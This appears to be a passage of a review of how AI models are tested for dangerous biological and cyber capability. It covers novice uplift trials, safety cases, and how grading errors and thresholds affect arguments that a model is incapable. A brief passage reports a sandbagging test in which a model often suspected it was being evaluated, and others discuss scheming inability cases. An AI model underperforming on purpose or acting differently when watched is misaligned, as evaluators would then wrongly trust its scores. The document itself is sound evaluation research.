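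*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies of novices, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That fits the headline results, but it doesn't fit the fragment choice well, since this was a purely digital task and nearly half of the people who requested materials still got it wrong with the models' help. Part of the difference between the studies may instead be that novices at the computer could paste an expert's question into the model, while those in the laboratory had to write their own.

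### Later models

The trial doesn't show how much current models would help. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five days, and both models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The reanalysis is evidence that today's models would have a larger effect, but it doesn't measure that effect, because better advice on old prompts helps only if a person gets it and can carry it out.

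Laboratory robots could also replace some of the manual work that novices found difficult. *ABC-Bench* (2026), one of the eight test sets in the study by Zhang and colleagues, includes a real-world check in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. That model dates from the same period as the trial, so the novices' manual errors did not limit what models of the time could do with the right equipment.

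In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project. The organisers also supplied the plasmids for virus production, so a person who had failed at cloning could still attempt it. A higher success rate with newer models would not by itself show that a novice could set up a laboratory and make a dangerous virus. The trial also didn't cover trained biologists, who can spot more of a model's mistakes and might gain more or less from its help.

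Developers have begun to publish trials with newer models, but these don't necessarily include laboratory work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the developer Reflection. Novices used either Beam or another model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, and graders checked the plans for 14 things a working protocol should contain. Plans from the Beam group scored lower. The comparison suggests that Beam adds little to what people could already get from Kimi K3, but it doesn't show how much either model adds to a web search, or whether any of the plans would work.

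Time is the main obstacle to repeating the laboratory trial for each new model. Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but this trial took more than a year to prepare and eight weeks to run. According to METR, its $1.9 million cost was comparable to that of a large biology benchmark.

A faster design gives everyone the same task and randomly assigns them an older or a newer model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was in software, where people can test an idea within minutes, so the figure can't be applied to biology.

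## How should a distorted score count in an argument that a model is not dangerous?

Developers seldom have time to run a trial with people before a release, so they mostly decide from test scores how strong a model's safeguards should be. UK AISI notes that people make an inability argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

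1. Causing the harm requires ability X.
2. The test measures X, or something easier that X requires.
3. The evaluators tested the model at its best.
4. The model scored below the threshold for X.
5. Therefore the model lacks X.

### A published template

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for years. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed version for cyberattacks.

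Goemans and colleagues give the example of a person without technical training who wants to attack critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled type of attacker. The developer uses capture-the-flag tasks as a stand-in for finding and exploiting real flaws, and sets the threshold by measuring how well apprentices do on the same tasks with only a search engine. Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest ways of causing harm, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

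They also list "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on. A hostile state may have better fine-tuning data than the evaluators had. Distortions in a score can also be defeaters, and they affect different premises.

| Premise | What can make it false |
|---|---|
| The harm requires X | There is another route to the harm |
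| The test measures X, or something X requires | Credit depends on something the harm doesn't need, such as a file format or an exact count of binders |
| The model was at its best | Refusals, tight budgets, missing tools, deliberate underperformance |
| The score is below the threshold | The grader rejects valid answers, or the threshold is too high |

Better grading cannot fix the first premise of Google DeepMind's argument, that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) gave the counterexample of the faulty software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. That damage required no stealth, only access to the right system and a failure of ordinary checks.

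The third premise covers deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by telling it that it might lose abilities or be held back from release if it scored high. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples the model's reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test, so the result is only partly reassuring.

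### False alarms and false reassurance

In an inability argument, the errors to worry about are those that lower a score, because they can lead a developer to put only light safeguards on a dangerous model. Errors that raise a score can cause a false alarm, in which the developer adds safeguards that the model doesn't need. If a model fails a multiple-choice test even though the options contain clues, the clues strengthen the case that it lacks the knowledge.

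There are two exceptions. An upward error in an expert baseline raises the threshold, which makes the model look safer. Errors in either direction can also hide progress when a developer compares a model with its predecessor. OpenAI decided in advance to investigate if GPT-5.5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-5.4 on a set of biochemistry questions. The measurement equation multiplies a real improvement by a − b, the gap between the share of valid answers the grader accepts and the share of failures it credits. If that gap were 0.6, a true gain of 30 points would be measured as 18, too small to trigger an investigation. The measured score rose by 1.35 points, from 30.97% to 32.32%, which would still be a small gain after correction.

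### How high could the true ability be?

Suppose a model scores 53% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the developer would consider it dangerous if it could really solve 54% of the problems. Taken at face value, the score just about supports an inability argument. But experts have checked a sample of the grading, and they estimate that the grader accepts between 75% and 95% of valid answers and credits between 2% and 10% of wrong ones. The correction from the measurement equation then gives the share of problems the model can solve:

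p = (s − b)/(a − b)

With s = 0.53, the four extreme combinations are:

| | b = 0.02 | b = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.95 | 0.51/0.93 = 55% | 0.43/0.85 = 51% |
| a = 0.75 | 0.51/0.73 = 70% | 0.43/0.65 = 66% |

So the true figure, p, is between 51% and 70%, and it is above the threshold in three of the four cases. Chance widens that range to roughly 40% to 83%, because on a test with 108 questions, a 95% interval around a score of 53% runs from about 44% to 62%.

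Only the top of the range matters for an inability argument. False acceptances can only have raised the score, so setting b to zero gives a ceiling that holds whatever b is:

p ≤ s/a

In the example, the ceiling is 0.53/0.75 = 71%, barely higher than the 70% in the table. A developer who wants to argue that a model lacks an ability can therefore mostly ignore b, but needs good evidence that a isn't low. Chance aside, the model is certain to be below a threshold t only if a is greater than s/t. The next table applies this rule to the example and to some of OpenAI's published scores, treating each threshold as a fixed level of ability.

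| Test | Score | Threshold | Share of valid answers the grader must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 53% | 54% | 98% |
| ProtocolQA, GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 54% | 81% |
| ProtocolQA, GPT-5.5 | 37.3% | 54% | 69% |
| DNA design, GPT-5.5 | 13.8% | 80% | 17% |
| Picking the protein that binds, GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 50% | 0.8% |

In the DNA design test, the model had to alter random sequences so that proteins that control genes would bind to them strongly. OpenAI compared the results with those of Ledidi, a simple program that anyone can download, and set the threshold at beating it 80% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored so far below the threshold that it would still have fallen short if the grader had missed four out of five of its real wins. This tolerance of grading errors is the best argument for keeping easy tests.

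A wide margin isn't always enough, though. The protein test has the widest margin in the table, but its scoring probably gave no credit to a model that named two proteins. For a model that usually names two, *a* may be close to zero, and then *s/a* puts no useful limit on *p*.

Extra attempts can also reduce a safety margin. OpenAI gave the model one attempt at each DNA sequence. If attempts were independent, eleven would be enough to raise the 13.8% success rate to 80%. Real attempts are rarely that independent, and a fair comparison would give Ledidi eleven attempts too. But a score below a single-attempt threshold doesn't rule out that a user could exceed it by trying repeatedly.

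### When experts and models share an answer key

The 54% threshold for ProtocolQA is a score that scientists got under the same kind of grading, so it also contains errors. If a and b are the same for the scientists and the model, part of the error cancels, and the one that scores higher is better, apart from chance, although the size of the gap is still wrong.

The cancellation fails if the grader treats valid answers from the two groups differently. Suppose it accepts 90% of the scientists' valid answers but only 80% of the model's, and never accepts a wrong answer. Then the scientists, who scored 54%, solved 60% of the problems, and the model, which scored 53%, solved 66%. The model appears slightly worse than the scientists although it is six points better. With GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 43.5%, the model's true figure would be 54%, still below the scientists' 60%. The ranking reverses only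 if the ratio of the scientists' acceptance rate to the model's is greater than the ratio of the scientists' score to the model's.

The bias could also favor the model. Models tend to write long answers, and a lenient grader may give credit for the right fix buried in a list, while a busy scientist who writes one sentence doesn't get that benefit. The model then looks more capable than it is, and the comparison produces a false alarm.

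Even a fair baseline is noisy when few people take the test. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists, among its objections to a Google DeepMind inability argument, that the comparison with humans reverses on two of five tasks. A threshold also turns tiny differences in score into different verdicts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67% on its tacit-knowledge test, "just above" the expert baseline of 80%. On 60 questions, that is 49 right answers against 48, so one wrong entry in the answer key could decide whether the model scores above the baseline.

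### A lower bound cannot show inability

OpenAI sensibly describes its results as a lower bound, but an inability argument needs an upper bound. A model that can solve at least 37% of a set of problems might be able to solve 54%. To get an upper bound from a lower bound, a developer has to add a claim about how much more ability someone else could bring out, and few developers state a number for that.

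Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds conservatively to make up for it. The pieces above give a rough way to do this. Let t be the level of true ability that would be dangerous, a the lowest plausible acceptance rate, and g the most that better methods could multiply the model's success by. Then the developer should become concerned at a score of

a·t/g

If t is 54%, a is 0.8 and g is 1.5, the alarm should go off at 29%, not 54%. GPT-5.5's score of 37.3% on ProtocolQA would set it off. The value of g here is invented, and a developer would have to estimate it for each test, for example from how the score rises with the token budget. A lower alarm level also causes more false alarms, which is a reason not to choose pessimistic values for everything.

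Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on the stakes. Suppose unneeded safeguards cause a loss of C and a missed danger causes a loss of L. If safeguards would prevent the loss from a dangerous model, they are worth having when the probability that the model is dangerous is greater than C/(C + L). If L is ten times C, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%.

Developers have in effect accepted this reasoning at their lower risk levels for biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card reports that the company treated the product as High although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 for a similar reason. Ho and Berg quote the company as saying that "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible. If developers must add safeguards unless they can rule out the danger, a borderline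 low score doesn't justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 at High, for example, even though it scored below the experts on ProtocolQA.

### What happens at the higher levels

Inability arguments still matter at the levels above, and developers are making them with less confidence. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers help with creating novel chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It was again uncertain about Mythos 5.1 in September. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion for 5.1 but noted that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of it and had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May. For Mythos 5.2, outsiders cannot check the fourth premise at all because the cut-off for the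 human-graded exercise is missing, which Mowshowitz complained about.

OpenAI's cyber tests show how quickly such an argument can stop holding. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range, and its capture-the-flag scores were too close to the maximum to be useful, so neither test could still support a claim that the model was incapable. OpenAI ruled out the Critical level with much harder tests, which gave the model large budgets to look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software and turn them into working attacks. GPT-5.5 ran research campaigns for days and found credible leads, some of which gave it partial control over the software, but it never produced a complete attack of the required severity.

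This was a better basis for an inability argument than most. The task closely resembled the harm itself, an attack either works or it doesn't, and the budget was large. But the model had come fairly close. Four months later, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which it released in September as its first model at that level.

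OpenAI's definition of Critical also makes inability harder to show. In *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical if it can develop previously unknown attacks on many hardened systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. A developer therefore has to rule out both. In its stealth argument, by contrast, Google DeepMind argues that severe harm would require both stealth and an awareness of the model's own situation, so it is enough to show that the model lacks one of them. That case is easier to make, but it works only if the harm does require both.

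Google DeepMind has also used low scores to draw conclusions about models it hadn't tested yet. Barrett and colleagues describe the rule in its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled round of tests will not reach the dangerous level. The rule depends on a large enough gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level. Grading errors and a flattened scale, on which real progress looks small, both make that gap hard to judge. The few months between GPT-5.5 and Astra suggest that the gap may need to be very large.

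OpenAI retired its capture-the-flag set once it was saturated, meaning that scores were near the top. Anthropic still reports a test of automated influence campaigns on which a version of Mythos 5.1 trained not to refuse scored in the range for a higher level of concern, but it notes that the test appears saturated and relies on simulation. Both responses are reasonable, since a high score on a test that every recent model passes is weak evidence of danger. But retiring the tests that models pass and keeping the ones they fail can hide a model's capability. Suppose a developer has ten tests, two of which are broken so that no model can pass them. A strong model passes the other eight and the developer retires those, so the next report shows the model below the threshold on every remaining test. Developers don't always keep the tests that models fail, and OpenAI dropped its protein-binding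 test while scores were still very low. Still, anyone reading a report that contains only low scores should ask which tests were removed.

### Easy tests or realistic ones?

Righetti writes in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, because the test is so much easier than making a weapon. When models pass, companies make the tests a little harder. Righetti worries that models will pass all of them before anyone has a result strong enough to justify expensive measures, such as pausing development. Righetti therefore proposes starting from a "gold standard" test and working backwards. People without expertise would each get $50,000, access to something like a garage laboratory, and about three months to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish, including finding the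 protocol and buying the equipment themselves. Half would have AI and half would have only the internet.

Ho and Berg likewise consider low scores a good sign and high scores highly ambiguous, and they want harder tests. They are more doubtful that even laboratory trials would show whether a model is dangerous. A trial may overstate the danger if it supplies the equipment, or understate it if it is too short and its participants are less determined than real attackers.

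Whether an easy or a realistic test is better depends on what the developer wants to show. What counts is how much more likely the result would be if the model had the dangerous ability than if it didn't. Barrett and colleagues weighed Google DeepMind's evidence in this way, though they gave only verbal ratings because the probabilities were so subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tasks Google designed, and weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. With invented numbers, and even odds before the test that the model has the ability:

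| Test | Capable model passes | Incapable model passes | Chance of ability after a fail | Chance of ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, run well | 98% | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| Easy, with a narrow key and a tight budget | 60% | 20% | 33% | 75% |
| Hard and realistic | 80% | 5% | 17% | 94% |

A fail on the well-run easy test is the best evidence of inability in the table, and the only result that falls below the 9% cut-off from the earlier example. A pass on the realistic test is the best evidence of danger. Righetti is therefore right that easy tests can't justify costly action, but a developer can reasonably cite a clear failure on an easy test as a good reason not to take it.

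The middle row shows the case to watch for. The test is the same easy one, but downward errors make capable models fail it 40% of the time, and a model that fails still has a one in three chance of having the ability. Righetti's post gives a real example, in which a developer was relieved to learn that models did far worse than PhD scientists at troubleshooting protocols. The post adds in a footnote that the scientists could use tools and the models couldn't.

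Running more tests helps less than it seems to if the tests share a fault. If each of four tests had a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and the errors were independent, all four would miss it about once in 600 cases. If the errors had a shared cause, such as the same token limit, all four could miss it one time in five. The four prediction tests behind OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is not Critical in biology avoid the problem of a narrow answer key, but a weakness in how OpenAI drew out the model's ability could affect all four.

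Realistic tests need a threshold too, and Righetti admits not knowing whether a success rate of 5% or 50% among participants should cause alarm. The question is now practical, because about 5% of the novices with AI finished all the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial. Righetti suggests that developers and governments agree on the tests before they see the results. That seems right, and they should agree on the threshold then too.

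### What should a report disclose?

Outsiders can judge an argument that a model is not dangerous only if they know how the developer got the score behind it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a list of reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA. Of the 23 criteria in total, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, but only eight were fully met by any.

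OpenAI published recommendations in May 2026. It asks evaluators to state what claim a test is meant to support, because a fixed set-up suits comparisons between models, while a claim about what a model can do requires the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably build. It also asks them to report the budget, the expected cost per success, and how they looked for known problems. The recommendations address some of the errors that matter for an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability much better than others.

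| Error | Would a report that followed the recommendations reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Budget too small | Yes, including whether the score was still rising |
| Refusals counted as failures | Yes, with the number of samples affected |
| Reward hacking and contamination | Yes, with the effect on the score |
| Valid answers marked wrong | Perhaps |
| Clues in the answer options | No |
| Expert baseline set too high, or graded differently | No |

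The recommendations are strongest on the third premise. OpenAI calls avoidable failure to bring out a model's ability "a measurement failure", and asks evaluators to describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest feasible budget. This advice was written for outside evaluators, but OpenAI's own reports would benefit from following it. For example, the GPT-5.5 card, published a month earlier, gives no token limits for the biology tests that OpenAI ran itself.

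They are weaker on the fourth premise. OpenAI discusses wrong keys and unfair scoring under the heading of broken problems, but leaves them out of its closing checklist. The checks it lists there are for model behavior, such as refusing or exploiting a loophole, whereas a wrong key is a fault in the test. The checklist also omits the number of experts behind a baseline, the time and tools they had, and the percentile the figure represents. An evaluator could follow every item and still publish a score of 53% when it should be 70%.

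The most useful addition would be for experts to check a random sample of rejected answers by hand and report how many were valid. The sample can be small when the score is far below the threshold. GPT-5.5's 37.3% on ProtocolQA is about 40 right answers out of 108, so at least 19 of the 68 rejected answers would have to be valid for it to reach 54%. If 19 were valid, experts who reviewed ten of the 68 at random would have only a 3% chance of finding none of them. A model with 57 right answers, or 53%, would reach 54% if just two of its 51 rejected answers were valid, and experts would have to review 42 of the 51 to be equally confident of finding at least one.
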